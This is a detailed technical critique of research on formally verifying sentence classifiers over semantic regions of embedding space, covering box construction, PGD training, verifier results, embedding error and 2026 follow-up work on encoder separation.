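On R-U-A-Robot, the semantic boxes built from word changes contain 47.67% of the test sentences, and Marabou certified 11.69% of the boxes using the ordinary classifier. Both percentages are higher than those for the ε = 0.05 cubes, though the boxes' average volume is only 1.28 times as large. On the medical set, Casadio and colleagues built boxes from Polyjuice rewrites that contain 28.74% of the test sentences, and Marabou certified 61.57% of these boxes.

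Casadio and colleagues conclude that semantic boxes are more precise, meaning that their shape fits the sentences better than a cube of similar size. The medical coverage results support this only weakly. The Polyjuice boxes contain 3,222 of the 11,209 test sentences, 28 more than the cubes, but have about 200 times the volume.

The Polyjuice boxes have about 200 times the average volume of the ε = 0.05 cubes, but in 30 dimensions that corresponds to sides only about 19% longer. Cubes with ε = 0.06 would be a fairer comparison, because their average volume would be roughly the same as that of the Polyjuice boxes. They would contain everything the ε = 0.05 cubes contain, so only 28 more sentences would be enough to match the Polyjuice boxes. I wouldn't be surprised if they contained more than 28 additional sentences, though Casadio and colleagues give no figure for cubes of this size.

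The case for precision is stronger for certification. Marabou verified 61.57% of the Polyjuice boxes and 37.96% of the cubes, while ERAN verified 50.09% and 5%. Boxes built from character changes did about as well as the word boxes on the medical set (64% to 67% with Marabou) but worse on R-U-A-Robot (4% to 10%).

Even here, average volume is a poor control for size. A box twice as wide in every direction has about a billion times the volume, so a few of the largest boxes can determine the average. The typical Polyjuice box could be much smaller than a cube, which could be why Marabou certifies it. The median volume would help separate the effect of shape from that of size, but Casadio and colleagues report only averages and totals.

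A box's volume also depends on the scale of the encoder's vectors. With two larger encoders built on GPT models, the boxes were 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger in volume than with Sentence-BERT. Multiplying every vector by 60 would increase the volume by about that much ($60^{30}$ is about $10^{53}$) without moving any sentence into or out of a box.

The volume of the regions is a poor guide to how much unseen text they contain, because altered sentences and the regions both lie near the original sentences rather than being spread evenly through the space. Casadio and colleagues present it as encouraging that the word boxes fill only about 6 parts in $10^{23}$ of the box around the whole training set, but the ε = 0.05 cubes fill a similarly tiny fraction and still contain 38.47% of the test set.

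### Training on the worst point in a region

A classifier trained in the ordinary way learns from the sentences themselves, and nothing in its training concerns the rest of the box. Casadio and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for finding inputs that a network handles badly, to bring in the other points. Starting from an embedded sentence x(0) with correct class y, the search repeats

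$$x(t+1) = \text{proj}_S\big[\,x(t) + \gamma \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x(t), y))\,\big].$$

L is the loss, which is large when the classifier gives y a low score. Its gradient shows which way to change each coordinate to increase the loss, and γ sets the size of the step. If a step leaves the region S, the projection moves the point back, which for a box means resetting any coordinate that has passed its limit to that limit. Training then includes the loss at the final point, so the classifier learns to classify that point correctly too.

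PGD normally works on cubes, with the same step size in every direction. A semantic box may be 0.2 wide in one direction and 0.02 in another, so a step of 0.05 would cross the entire narrow side. Casadio and colleagues therefore let the step size γ differ between coordinates.

A small example shows how this differs from data augmentation, which only adds the altered sentences to the training set. Suppose a sentence and its altered version lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the classifier's score is $x_2 - x_1 + 0.5$. Both points score 0.5, which is correct, so augmentation reveals no error. But the box around them includes the corner (1, 0), where the score is −0.5. Starting at (0, 0), PGD increases $x_1$, cannot decrease $x_2$ because it is already at its limit, and ends at that corner, so the classifier trains on the point that prevents certification.

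On R-U-A-Robot, PGD training on the word boxes raised their verifiability from 11.69% to 45.12%. On the medical set, training on the Polyjuice boxes raised their verifiability from 61.57% to 82.24%. Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each dataset, to 92.37% on R-U-A-Robot and 93.49% on the medical set. Training did not change the regions, so their generalisability stayed the same. Very large regions remained hard to certify even after training. The single shrunken box was still uncertified, and no set of cluster boxes exceeded 6% verifiability.

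Some of the gain may come from the classifier answering "yes" more readily. In a later experiment on R-U-A-Robot, with boxes that also included rewrites by Vicuna, PGD training raised recall (the share of questions about identity that the classifier catches) from 91.29% to 98.63%. Precision (the share of flagged sentences that are such questions) fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. This trade-off is sensible for a filter that must not miss a question, but answering "yes" more often automatically raises verifiability on positive regions.

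### Why augmentation lowered verifiability

Adding Polyjuice rewrites to the medical training set reduced the verifiability of the Polyjuice boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%, and that of the ε = 0.05 cubes from 37.96% to 5.77%. This seems odd, because the added examples were of the kind that should have helped.

Overfitting is a plausible explanation. With character changes added to the medical data, training accuracy rose from 96.32% to 99.08% while test accuracy fell from 94.49% to 93.46%. A network that fits its training points this closely can bend its decision boundary around individual sentences, so the boundary may cut through a box even when every sentence used to draw the box is on the correct side.

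The effect is not universal, although Casadio and colleagues describe it that way. Marabou verified a larger share of every kind of semantic box when character changes were added to the training on R-U-A-Robot. For word boxes, the share rose from 11.69% to 13.90%. ERAN verified fewer word boxes after the same training (0.24%, down from 1.80%). Its bounds presumably became looser on the new network, so the verifier accounts for at least part of the drop.

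### Does the training need to know about language?

Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of semantic regions plays the key role in successful training, but their control network, trained by PGD on plain ε = 0.05 cubes, achieved about nine tenths of the improvement that came from training on word boxes. Marabou certified 41.93% of the R-U-A-Robot word boxes with the control network, 45.12% with the network trained on word boxes, and 11.69% with an ordinarily trained network.

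On the medical set, the result depends on the verifier. With Marabou, cube training reached 66.22% on the Polyjuice boxes, far below the 82.24% from training on those boxes. With ERAN, cube training was slightly ahead, at 59.76% against 57.36%. For boxes built from character changes, the two kinds of training were within a few points of each other with either verifier. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on bad points in some region of about the right size, with the linguistic shape adding less. The one large exception is the Marabou result on the Polyjuice boxes, and that experiment would be worth repeating.

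### Other verifiers and another shape

For the best medical combination, the Polyjuice boxes and the network trained on them, Casadio and colleagues compared several verifiers:

| Verifier | Shape | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | box | 57.36% |
| CORA | zonotope | 55.73% |
| CORA | box | 29.10% |

αβ-CROWN verified about 60 more boxes than Marabou, or six points. Since Marabou is a complete verifier, this suggests that it ran out of time on some of them, so its figures are best read as lower bounds on what is provable.

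A zonotope is the set of points $c + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$ with each $\lambda_i$ between −1 and 1, where $c$ is the centre and the vectors $g_i$ can point in any direction. In two dimensions, zonotopes include slanted parallelograms and hexagons, which can fit a diagonal cloud of points more closely than a box can. CORA, an incomplete verifier that accepts both shapes, certified almost twice as many zonotopes as boxes. But a tighter shape may leave out more unseen sentences, and the comparison doesn't report generalisability for zonotopes.

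The R-U-A-Robot figures for cubes, character boxes and word boxes are identical to those Casadio and colleagues published in 2023 to demonstrate ANTONIO, so the two papers report the same experiments, not a result and its replication. The group also contributed a benchmark made with ANTONIO to the 2024 verification competition. It was the competition's first language-processing benchmark, and it lets other teams test their verifiers on the same problems.

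### Coverage by certified regions only

A certificate protects an unseen sentence only if the region containing it is certified. Casadio and colleagues describe generalisability as a property of verified regions, but their main figures must count all regions, certified or not, because the shrunken box has a generalisability of 50.91% and a verifiability of zero. They also note that generalisability stays the same when the network changes, which could not happen if the figures counted only certified regions.

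So it would be wrong to read 47.67% as the share of altered sentences with a guarantee. A rough estimate is the product of the two measures, which assumes that certified regions contain their proportional share of the test set. (The products below are not figures from the study.)

| Regions | Contain | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, PGD on the same regions | Product after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
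| R-U-A-Robot, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 98.22% | 1.9% |
| R-U-A-Robot, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 1.79% | 18.46% | 7.1% |
| R-U-A-Robot, word boxes | 47.67% | 11.69% | 45.12% | 21.5% |
| Medical, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | 99.60% | 0.1% |
| Medical, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 37.96% | 62.57% | 17.8% |
| Medical, Polyjuice boxes | 28.74% | 61.57% | 82.24% | 23.6% |

The certification rates come from ERAN for the small cubes and from Marabou for the rest. The proportional assumption could make the estimate too high or too low. Certified regions are probably smaller than average and so contain fewer altered sentences, but regions overlap, so a sentence in an uncertified region may also lie in a certified one. On this estimate, between a fifth and a quarter of the altered sentences have a guarantee in the best cases, and semantic boxes do better than cubes, mainly because verifiers can certify more of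 them.

A later experiment in the same study counts only certified boxes. Each box encloses a sentence and up to 16 altered versions of it, of which five change characters, six change words and five are rewrites by Vicuna. The percentage of test sentences inside certified boxes was close to the percentage of boxes certified. On R-U-A-Robot, 15.92% of boxes were certified after PGD training, and they contained 19.00% of test sentences. On the medical set, the corresponding figures were 58.71% and 58.82% before PGD training, and 70.61% and 70.05% after it.

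The match would be this close if the test sentences were the same alterations that defined the boxes. Each certified box would then contain all of its own alterations, and coverage would equal the share of boxes certified, apart from overlaps. Casadio and colleagues use the same notation for both sets, and the size of the test set is consistent with 16 alterations per sentence, minus some missing Vicuna rewrites. If the sets are the same, these percentages don't measure coverage of unseen text.

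The 19% is also far below the 94.66% of positive sentences that the same R-U-A-Robot network correctly recognised in an altered test set. Most of its correct answers to altered questions would therefore lack a certificate.

### Test sentences from the same generators

The main experiments have a milder version of this problem. Six of the eleven types of alteration in the R-U-A-Robot test set are the word changes that define the word boxes. If Casadio and colleagues applied each type equally often, word changes make up 55% of the test set. Boxes that contain most word changes and hardly any misspellings could then produce the coverage of 47.67%. A breakdown by type would show whether this happened, but the study reports only the total.

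Some test sentences may be exact copies of sentences used to draw the boxes. Three of the word rules, for negation, verb number and tense, involve no random choice as described, so applying one of them twice to "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" gives the same string twice. If one copy is used to draw a box, the other is inside that box by construction. These three rules would account for 27% of an evenly divided test set. It seems that nobody removed the duplicates, since 144,500 is exactly 50 times 2,890 and deleting repeated strings would probably not have left a round number per sentence.

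The medical test set is harder to reconstruct. Four applications of each listed type would give about 47,000 sentences, but the set has 11,209. That total matches a single application of each of the eleven rule-based types plus 330 Polyjuice rewrites. If so, nearly all the test sentences come from generators that were not used to draw the Polyjuice boxes. The medical figure of 28.74% would then be the fairer test of the two, and semantic boxes have almost no advantage over cubes there.

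### How often a new alteration should stay in its box

A short calculation, which Casadio and colleagues do not make, gives a sense of how much a box around a few points ought to contain. Suppose n alterations of a sentence define a box and a new alteration comes from the same random process. If all n + 1 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each is equally likely to have the largest value in a given coordinate. The new one has the largest value with probability 1/(n + 1) and the smallest with the same probability, so it falls outside the box in that coordinate with probability 2/(n + 1). If k coordinates are independent, it stays inside all of them with probability

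$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{n+1}\right)^k.$$

With n = 7, the chance that a new alteration falls inside the box is 75% in one coordinate and $0.75^{30}$, or about 0.02%, in all thirty. This slightly overstates the chance for the word boxes, which enclose the original and six alterations rather than seven alterations. A box would have to be built from about 87 alterations to contain half of all new ones.

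The word boxes contain 47.67% of the unseen text, more than two thousand times the prediction. The most likely cause of the gap is the assumption that the coordinates are independent. If they all moved together, the chance of staying inside a box would be 75%, regardless of how many there were. The observed figure corresponds to between two and three independent coordinates.

Dependence arises partly because some alterations move the vector much farther than others. Dropping "a" from a question may barely move it, while dropping "chatbot" may move it a long way. Suppose the box is drawn around the original vector and six alterations that move it far, each as likely to increase a coordinate as to decrease it. A new alteration that moves the vector only a tiny distance will leave the box in a given coordinate only if all six large changes moved that coordinate in the opposite direction, which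 has a probability of 1 in 64. Even if the coordinates are independent, the new vector's chance of staying inside in all 30 is $(63/64)^{30}$, or 62%. A box stretched by a few drastic changes will therefore contain most slight changes, but usually not another drastic one.

Neighbouring boxes also raise the figure. The R-U-A-Robot grammar produces many sentences that differ by a word or a misspelling, so an altered sentence that falls outside its own box can fall inside a neighbouring one. The repeated strings raise the figure further, because a copy of a point that defined a box always falls inside it.

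The plain cubes help test these explanations because they don't use alterations, yet they contain 38.47% of the R-U-A-Robot test set. Much of the coverage must therefore come from slight changes staying close to the original sentence. The word boxes add nine percentage points. Exact copies could make up as much as 27% of the test set, and if enough of them fall outside the cubes, they could account for all nine points.

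## How often the regions include sentences of another meaning

A region that contains many unseen sentences is useful only if they have the meaning it is meant to cover. If a box certified for questions about identity also contains "are you a doctor?", the certificate guarantees a wrong answer to that question. Casadio and colleagues looked for such cases by altering sentences of the opposite class and checking whether any landed in the boxes. In their worst result, about three of some 3,000 boxes contained one. This is weaker evidence about the encoder than it appears, because of the sentences they tried and the way certification affects the count.

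### Embedding error

Suppose the regions $S_1, \dots, S_l$ are all meant for class c, and V is a finite set of embedded sentences whose correct class is something else. Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one member of V:

$$F = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbb{I}\,[\,V \cap S_i \neq \emptyset\,],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A region with one wrong sentence counts the same as a region with fifty. Casadio and colleagues also define a rate of false positives, which is the share of V that lies in at least one region. This is the generalisability formula applied to the wrong class.

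Take five invented regions meant for questions about identity, and test them with eight negative sentences:

| Region | Negative sentences inside | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | none | yes |
| $S_2$ | "are you a doctor?", "are you a liar?" | no |
| $S_3$ | "are you a liar?" | yes |
| $S_4$ | none | yes |
| $S_5$ | none | no |

Two of the five regions contain a negative sentence, so the embedding error is 40%. Two of the eight sentences lie in a region, so the false positive rate is 25%. If only certified regions can count as errors, only $S_3$ counts, which is 20% of all regions or 33% of the certified ones. Adding five tiny regions that contain no sentence from V would reduce the embedding error from 40% to 20%, even though the same two regions would still contain a negative sentence.

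An earlier version of the preprint called the measure *falsifiability*, because a wrong sentence inside a certified region "falsifies the verification guarantee". The new name is better, since the theorem remains true even then, and N does give class c to every point in the region. Such a sentence instead falsifies the specification, which claims that every sentence in the region ought to get class c. The proof and the error concern different claims, so a region can be formally verified and also contain errors, which Casadio and colleagues describe as seemingly paradoxical. Both versions describe the measure in words as a number of unwanted sentences, although the published formula counts regions.

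### Two ways for a wrong sentence to get in

A box may contain a sentence of another class because the encoder places that sentence among the paraphrases, or because the program that alters sentences produced it and the box was drawn to include it. Casadio and colleagues intend embedding error to measure both effects together.

Their introduction illustrates the danger with Vicuna's rephrasing about enjoying conversation, quoted earlier. Vicuna did write that sentence, but Casadio and colleagues only ask the reader to suppose that its vector lies in a certified region and do not report that it did. (If it was one of the rewrites used to draw the box around its source, it lies in that box by construction, and the open question is whether the verifier certified the box.)

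Embedding error would not count this example even if it were real. Each altered sentence keeps the label of its original, and V contains only altered versions of *negative* sentences. Vicuna made the question about enjoying conversation from a positive sentence, so it would count as positive. If it also appeared in the test set for generalisability, it would raise that score. A bad rewrite can increase embedding error only indirectly, by stretching a box so far that some altered negative sentence falls inside it.

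The opposite mistake is also possible. If an alteration turns a negative sentence into a real question about identity, a box that contains the altered sentence is correct, but the measure counts this as an error.

### The sentences they tried

The boxes are the mixed ones described earlier, each drawn around a positive sentence and up to 16 altered versions of it. Casadio and colleagues altered the negative sentences with the same tools. Their counts of altered negative sentences, broken down by type, add up as follows:

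| Dataset | Source sentences | Character changes | Word changes | Vicuna rewrites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | 2,890 | 14,450 | 17,309 | 8,511 | 40,270 |
| Medical | 1,052 | 5,260 | 6,312 | 1,137 | 12,709 |

(The number of source sentences is an inference from five character changes for each.)

Besides Sentence-BERT, Casadio and colleagues tried two larger encoders built on GPT, the Sentence-GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Each encoder produces different vectors, so each needs its own boxes and classifiers. For each encoder, they trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another with PGD on the boxes, then ran Marabou. They also repeated this after discarding altered sentences whose vectors pointed in too different a direction from the original's.

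Embedding error was above zero in five of a reported twelve experiments across the medical and R-U-A-Robot datasets, all five on R-U-A-Robot. The highest value was 0.09%, for Sentence-BERT with the PGD-trained classifier. The experiments measured embedding error only for the mixed boxes, with and without the discarding step, so there are no figures for ε-cubes, clusters or boxes built from a single kind of alteration.

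For the worst case, they list three altered negative sentences that landed in boxes meant for questions about identity:

| Negative sentence in the dataset | Altered version found in a box |
|---|---|
| Are you a chump? | You a chump |
| Are you a liar | You a liar |
| (a question whether computers having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human") | if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person |

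Word deletion may explain the first two errors. Deleting a word from "Are you a robot?" can give "You a robot?" or "Are you a?", and a box around both extends in the directions of a missing verb and a missing noun. "You a chump" has the same form as "You a robot?" with a different noun, so it could plausibly fall inside that box. Casadio and colleagues do not say which boxes contained these sentences, so this is a guess. If it is right, sentences with other nouns in the same template might fall inside the same boxes, and a short program could test a few thousand of them.

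In the third, odder pair, the original is a question about whether "you" are a computer or a human. Many people would take this for a question about identity, but it is labelled negative in the dataset. The altered version replaces "you" with "it", which does change the meaning of the question.

Casadio and colleagues suspect that some errors reflect noisy labels in R-U-A-Robot. They point to "are robot you you a", which is labelled negative in the training data because it is ungrammatical. Reordering the words of "Are you a robot" and repeating one produces this string, so the program that draws the boxes could generate it from a positive sentence. An expert practitioner annotated the medical set, which may help explain its clean result.

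They conclude that the problem exists but is less severe than one might fear, and that developers could in theory remove the few bad regions. They also recommend that every paper on verifying language classifiers report embedding error.

### Why a certified box rarely contains a known negative

Casadio and colleagues seem to count an embedding error only when the region that contains the sentence is certified. The definition of embedding error does not involve the classifier, so two networks verified on the same boxes should have the same embedding error. But they attribute their highest value to a particular network, and they introduce the measure as one of *verified* subspaces.

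The percentage still appears to be a share of all the boxes. Marabou certified 15.92% of the R-U-A-Robot boxes for this network, or about 540 if there were 3,400. A single bad box among 540 would already be 0.18%, twice the reported figure, whereas three among 3,400 is 0.09%. (An average over repeated runs could give other fractions.) On this reading, the share of *certified* boxes that contain a known wrong sentence is

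$$\frac{0.09\%}{15.92\%} \approx 0.6\%,$$

or about one in 180. That is still low, but it is the more relevant figure for someone who relies on a certificate, and it is six times the published one.

Counting only certified boxes has a larger effect on what the measure can detect. As shown earlier, a verifier cannot certify a box for the positive class if it contains a negative sentence that N classifies correctly. So any negative sentence in a certified box is one that N misclassifies. If the encoder puts "are you a doctor?" in the middle of a hundred boxes and N correctly rejects it, none of those boxes will be certified and embedding error will be zero. The encoder's failure lowers verifiability instead.

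About 84% of the R-U-A-Robot boxes were not certified even after PGD training. Some of them probably fail because they contain negative sentences, but we can't tell how many from the published error rate, which covers only certified boxes. Computing the rate for all the boxes would be easy, since it uses the same formula. It would be a better measure of the encoder and the boxes than the published rate, which measures the finished product.

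PGD training can also raise the embedding error without changing which sentences the boxes contain. Suppose a box contains "You a chump" and an ordinarily trained network rejects that sentence. The box fails verification, so the sentence is not counted as an embedding error. PGD training penalises the network for rejecting any point in the box. If the training succeeds, the network accepts the whole box, Marabou certifies it, and the sentence is counted, so verifiability and embedding error rise together. The highest error belongs to a PGD-trained network, which is consistent with this explanation, but a difference of a few boxes is too small to establish the pattern.

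### Few errors in the boxes, many outside them

A classifier can have a low embedding error and still raise false alarms often. On altered sentences from the R-U-A-Robot test set, the same PGD-trained network had a recall of 94.66% and a precision of 81.25%. For every 1,000 questions about identity, it would correctly flag about 947 and wrongly flag about 218 negative sentences. If the test set has roughly as many negatives as positives, that is more than a fifth of the negatives.

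The result was more extreme with the largest encoder, the 2.7-billion-parameter Sentence-GPT model. PGD training gave a recall of 98.99% and a precision of 58.46% on altered sentences, or about 700 false alarms for every 1,000 questions about identity. Yet no experiment had an embedding error above 0.09%. Fewer of the Sentence-GPT boxes were certified, so fewer could count towards that error.

Nearly all the false alarms must therefore come from points outside the certified boxes. A filter that responded only to sentences inside the boxes would seldom flag a negative by mistake, but it would miss most questions about identity. Casadio and colleagues suggest also using the classifier to catch questions that fall outside the boxes, but an operator who does this gets the classifier's false alarms as well.

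In this application, a false alarm does little harm. If someone types "You a liar" and the chatbot replies that it is a machine, the user may be puzzled, but nobody has been deceived. Casadio and colleagues certify only the class that the filter must not miss, so every error inside a certified region is a false alarm.

The same error would be serious in a system that certified regions for *safe* messages, because a dangerous message whose vector fell in such a region would provably get through. Casadio and colleagues make this point, so their remark that the problem is mild applies to the first kind of filter.

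### Negatives that the classifier had already seen

All the negative sentences in V are altered versions of training sentences that the classifier had learned to reject. Most character changes move a sentence's vector only slightly, so a classifier that rejects "are you a doctor?" by a reasonable margin will usually reject "are you a docter?" too. A box containing either sentence is therefore unlikely to be certified. Casadio and colleagues thus tested the sentences that the verifier is most likely to keep out of certified boxes.

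Negative sentences that were not in the training data would be a harder test. Casadio and colleagues had about 510 of these in R-U-A-Robot and 450 in the medical set. They used held-out sentences to measure precision and recall, but their definition of V uses the training data.

The clean medical result is particularly weak evidence. Five rewrites for each of the 1,052 source posts would make 5,260 Vicuna rewrites, but V contains only 1,137, and they make up 9% of V. The other 91% are misspellings and small changes of wording. The negative posts come from forums on non-medical subjects, and a misspelt post about something else is unlikely to resemble a question about symptoms. The test includes very few of the sentences that might be wrongly included in the regions, such as a question about a pet's illness or a character's injury in a film.

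The number 12,709 also overstates the size of the test, because the twelve or so alterations of each post are not independent attempts to find an error. If the 1,052 posts were a random sample that the classifier had never seen, finding no errors would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of similar posts have an alteration of the kinds tried that lands in a certified box. But the classifier had seen these posts, so that bound does not extend to new ones.

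The bound concerns the share of *posts* that cause an error, but the share of *regions* that contain a wrong sentence could be far higher. Adding sentences to V can never lower embedding error, and the number of possible sentences is unlimited. So the published percentage is a lower bound on the share of certified regions that contain a wrong sentence, provided that the altered negatives are in fact negative. Nobody has an upper bound. Casadio and colleagues did not run a program to search for negative sentences close to the centre of each box, and doing so would probably raise the figure.

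### Cutting out the negatives one already knows

Developers can also try to exclude wrong sentences when they draw the regions. Casadio and colleagues use two procedures to do this for their large geometric regions. The first, shrinking, applies the face-moving repair described earlier to each known negative sentence in turn. In each coordinate, the program considers only the face nearer to the negative sentence. It then moves whichever of these faces cuts off the fewest positive sentences.

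The earlier two-dimensional example shows the effect. The large box ran from 0.2 to 0.8 horizontally and from 0.2 to 0.9 vertically, and it contained "Do you know about robotics?" at (0.7, 0.3). Moving the nearer vertical side, the right one, to just under 0.7 would lose one positive sentence, "Am I talking to a machine?" at (0.8, 0.9). Moving the nearer horizontal side, the bottom one, to just above 0.3 would lose the other three. The program therefore moves the right side, which excludes the only positive sentence in the example that is not a variant of "Are you a robot?".

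The new box contains no known negative sentence, so its embedding error on the known negatives is zero by construction. But suppose someone types "Can you teach me robotics?" and the encoder puts it at (0.65, 0.3), which is inside the new box. The procedure could not exclude this sentence because it uses only the sentences on its list, and it moved the side of the box just far enough to exclude the known negative.

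Casadio and colleagues give the distance by which a face passes the sentence as $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding this distance to a coordinate such as 0.7 leaves the coordinate unchanged. Computed literally, the face lies exactly on the negative sentence, and the box contains that sentence because their definition of a box includes its faces. The code may handle this case differently, but the margin is zero in practice either way.

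Clustering first splits the positive sentences into groups using k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The program then draws a box around each group. In the example, two clusters could separate "Am I talking to a machine?" from the other three positive sentences. This time, the boxes would contain all four positive sentences but not the robotics question.

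Casadio and colleagues found that clustering was often enough to exclude the known negatives, but it doesn't guarantee this, so they applied shrinking afterwards. Clustering is somewhat more likely than shrinking to help with unseen negatives, because it removes the empty space between groups of positive sentences and any sentence that lies there, known or not. How much it helps is unknown, because they did not measure embedding error for the clusters. Rotating the axes has a similar effect, since a tighter box leaves less room for sentences of another meaning.

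Removing the few regions with errors has the same weakness as shrinking. Deleting three boxes would bring the published 0.09% down to zero but leave the other certified boxes, and any unknown sentences they contain, unchanged. A developer would then need a new set of negative sentences to find out whether anything had improved.

### Changes of meaning that leave the class alone

Embedding error counts a sentence only if its class is wrong, so a box that contains both "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a human?" has no error. This is the right way to count for the operator of this filter, but it means a low embedding error is not evidence that the boxes contain only paraphrases.

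The gap between class and meaning is widest on the medical set, where one class covers every medical subject. A box drawn around a question about painkillers and wine could also contain a question about antibiotics and milk, or the first question with "safe" changed to "dangerous", and neither would count as an error. The boxes could therefore mix any number of different medical questions and still produce zero errors.

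This would matter if the classes became finer. Casadio and colleagues propose a new filter built only around medical queries labelled as critical or serious risk. A question about mild heartburn would then be a negative sentence for a box drawn around a question about a heart attack. The existing result of zero would not carry over, because every negative in the present test is a post on another subject, whereas the new filter would have to separate medical questions from one another.

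The size of a region also affects its embedding error. An ε-cube of half-width 0.005 contains hardly any sentence except its own centre, so its embedding error would almost certainly be close to zero. As a region grows, its embedding error and generalisability can each stay the same or rise. A low error is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the regions contain a good number of the right sentences. In their best configurations, the certified boxes did contain 9,530 altered questions about identity and 10,964 altered medical queries. But those sentences may well be the ones used to define the boxes, whereas the negatives were not used in this way.

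### Later work

No later study seems to have counted the sentences with a different meaning inside certified regions of a sentence-embedding space. Two papers from 2026 address the same mismatch in other ways.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) compares two finite lists of edits to a text x. The first list, $G_{\text{inv}}(x)$, contains edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms and harmless typos. The second, $G_{\text{sig}}(x)$, contains edits that change it, such as negations, altered quantities and swapped roles. The quantity of interest is

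$$\Delta^2(x) = \min_{x' \in G_{\text{sig}}(x)} \|E(x') - E(x)\|^2 \;-\; \max_{x' \in G_{\text{inv}}(x)} \|E(x') - E(x)\|^2.$$

If this value is positive, every listed change of meaning moves the vector farther than every listed paraphrase. Otherwise, the encoder has failed around x. Unlike embedding error, this test can detect a change of meaning that leaves the class the same, such as replacing "robot" with "human".

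$\Delta^2$ also depends on which edits are listed. Adding edits to either list can only lower it, so a value that is positive for the edits tried may not stay positive when more are added. Nor does a positive value guarantee that a box around the paraphrases excludes sentences with another meaning. It does guarantee that a ball centered on E(x), just large enough to contain the paraphrases, excludes the listed changes of meaning. But the corners of a box around the same paraphrases can be farther from E(x) than any paraphrase is, and a sentence with another meaning could lie inside the box near one of those corners.

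The other paper, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026), concerns systems that embed images and text in one space. Instead of measuring the mismatch, it assumes that two embeddings that should match are never more than δ apart. The difference between the scores of two classes can then change by at most δ times the distance between the vectors that represent those classes, so a certificate with a larger margin than that still holds. A similar allowance could be made for a sentence encoder if someone could establish a value of δ for paraphrases.

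## Whether sentence encoders keep different meanings apart

A region around a sentence can include its paraphrases and exclude sentences with other meanings only if the encoder separates the two. Researchers can check this without a classifier or a verifier by embedding a sentence, some rewordings of it and some edits that change its meaning, then comparing their distances from the original. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that, in many encoders, heavily rewording a sentence moves its embedding farther than reversing its meaning with a single word.

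### The selective gap

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* reduces this comparison to one number for each text x, the selective gap $\Delta^2 = R_{\text{sig}}^2 - R_{\text{inv}}^2$. Here $R_{\text{inv}}^2$ is the squared distance from x to the farthest listed paraphrase, and $R_{\text{sig}}^2$ is the squared distance from x to the nearest listed change of meaning. The gap can be negative despite the square in its symbol. Neither distance is informative alone. For example, an encoder that gave every text the same vector would put all paraphrases at distance zero from x, along with all changes of meaning.

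Suppose x is "Are you a robot?" and an encoder places it at (0, 0). The other positions in this example are also invented:

| Sentence | Vector | Same meaning as x? | Squared distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a bot? | (0.2, 0.1) | yes | 0.05 |
| Am I talking to a machine? | (0.7, 0.1) | yes | 0.50 |
| Is he a robot? | (0.2, 0.4) | no | 0.20 |
| Do you own a robot? | (0.5, 0.6) | no | 0.61 |

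Here $R_{\text{inv}}^2$ is 0.50 and $R_{\text{sig}}^2$ is 0.20, so the gap is −0.30. A ball of radius $r$ around $x$ contains both paraphrases only if $r^2$ is at least 0.50 and excludes both of the other questions only if $r^2$ is below 0.20, so no radius does both. In general, a suitable radius exists exactly when the gap is positive.

A box can still work where the ball fails. The box that runs from 0 to 0.7 horizontally and from 0 to 0.1 vertically contains x and both paraphrases but neither of the other questions, because the paraphrases differ from x mostly in one direction and the changes of meaning differ partly in another. But a cube centred on x must extend 0.7 in every direction to contain "Am I talking to a machine?", and it then contains all the sentences in the table.

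### Gaps measured on questions and paragraphs

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* reports the gap for 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 changes of meaning for each question, and a panel of three other language models checked them. The gap was positive for 29.7% of the questions with text-embedding-3-large, a commercial encoder from OpenAI, and for 19.6% with all-mpnet-base-v2, an older open model. With either encoder, no ball centred on the question could separate the paraphrases from the changes of meaning for most of the 209 questions.

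This test is demanding because 25 paraphrases and 15 changes of meaning make 375 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order makes the gap negative. An encoder can therefore order most pairs correctly and still fail on most questions.

A breakdown by type of edit, again for text-embedding-3-large, gives some idea of where the failures come from:

| Edits that preserve the meaning | Edits that change it | Questions with a positive gap |
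|---|---|---|
| spacing, capitals, punctuation | a different name | 96.7% |
| spacing, capitals, punctuation | negation | 86.5% |
| synonyms | negation | 83.6% |
| full paraphrase | a different name | 84.7% |
| full paraphrase | a different attribute, such as a date | 45.0% |

All these percentages exceed 29.7% partly because the lists are shorter, and removing edits from a list can never reduce the gap. The differences between rows are more informative. Full paraphrases combined with a changed detail are the hardest case, and the chatbot filter has to deal with something similar. "Am I talking to a machine?" is a full paraphrase of "Are you a robot?", while "Do you own a robot?" changes only a detail or two. (This breakdown was exploratory and not part of the plan registered before the experiment.)

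The results were far better on 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens each. The gap was positive for all of them with text-embedding-3-large and for all but one with all-mpnet-base-v2. However, the size of the gap suggests a problem with the edits. These encoders produce vectors of length 1, for which squared distance and cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) are related by

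$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v).$$

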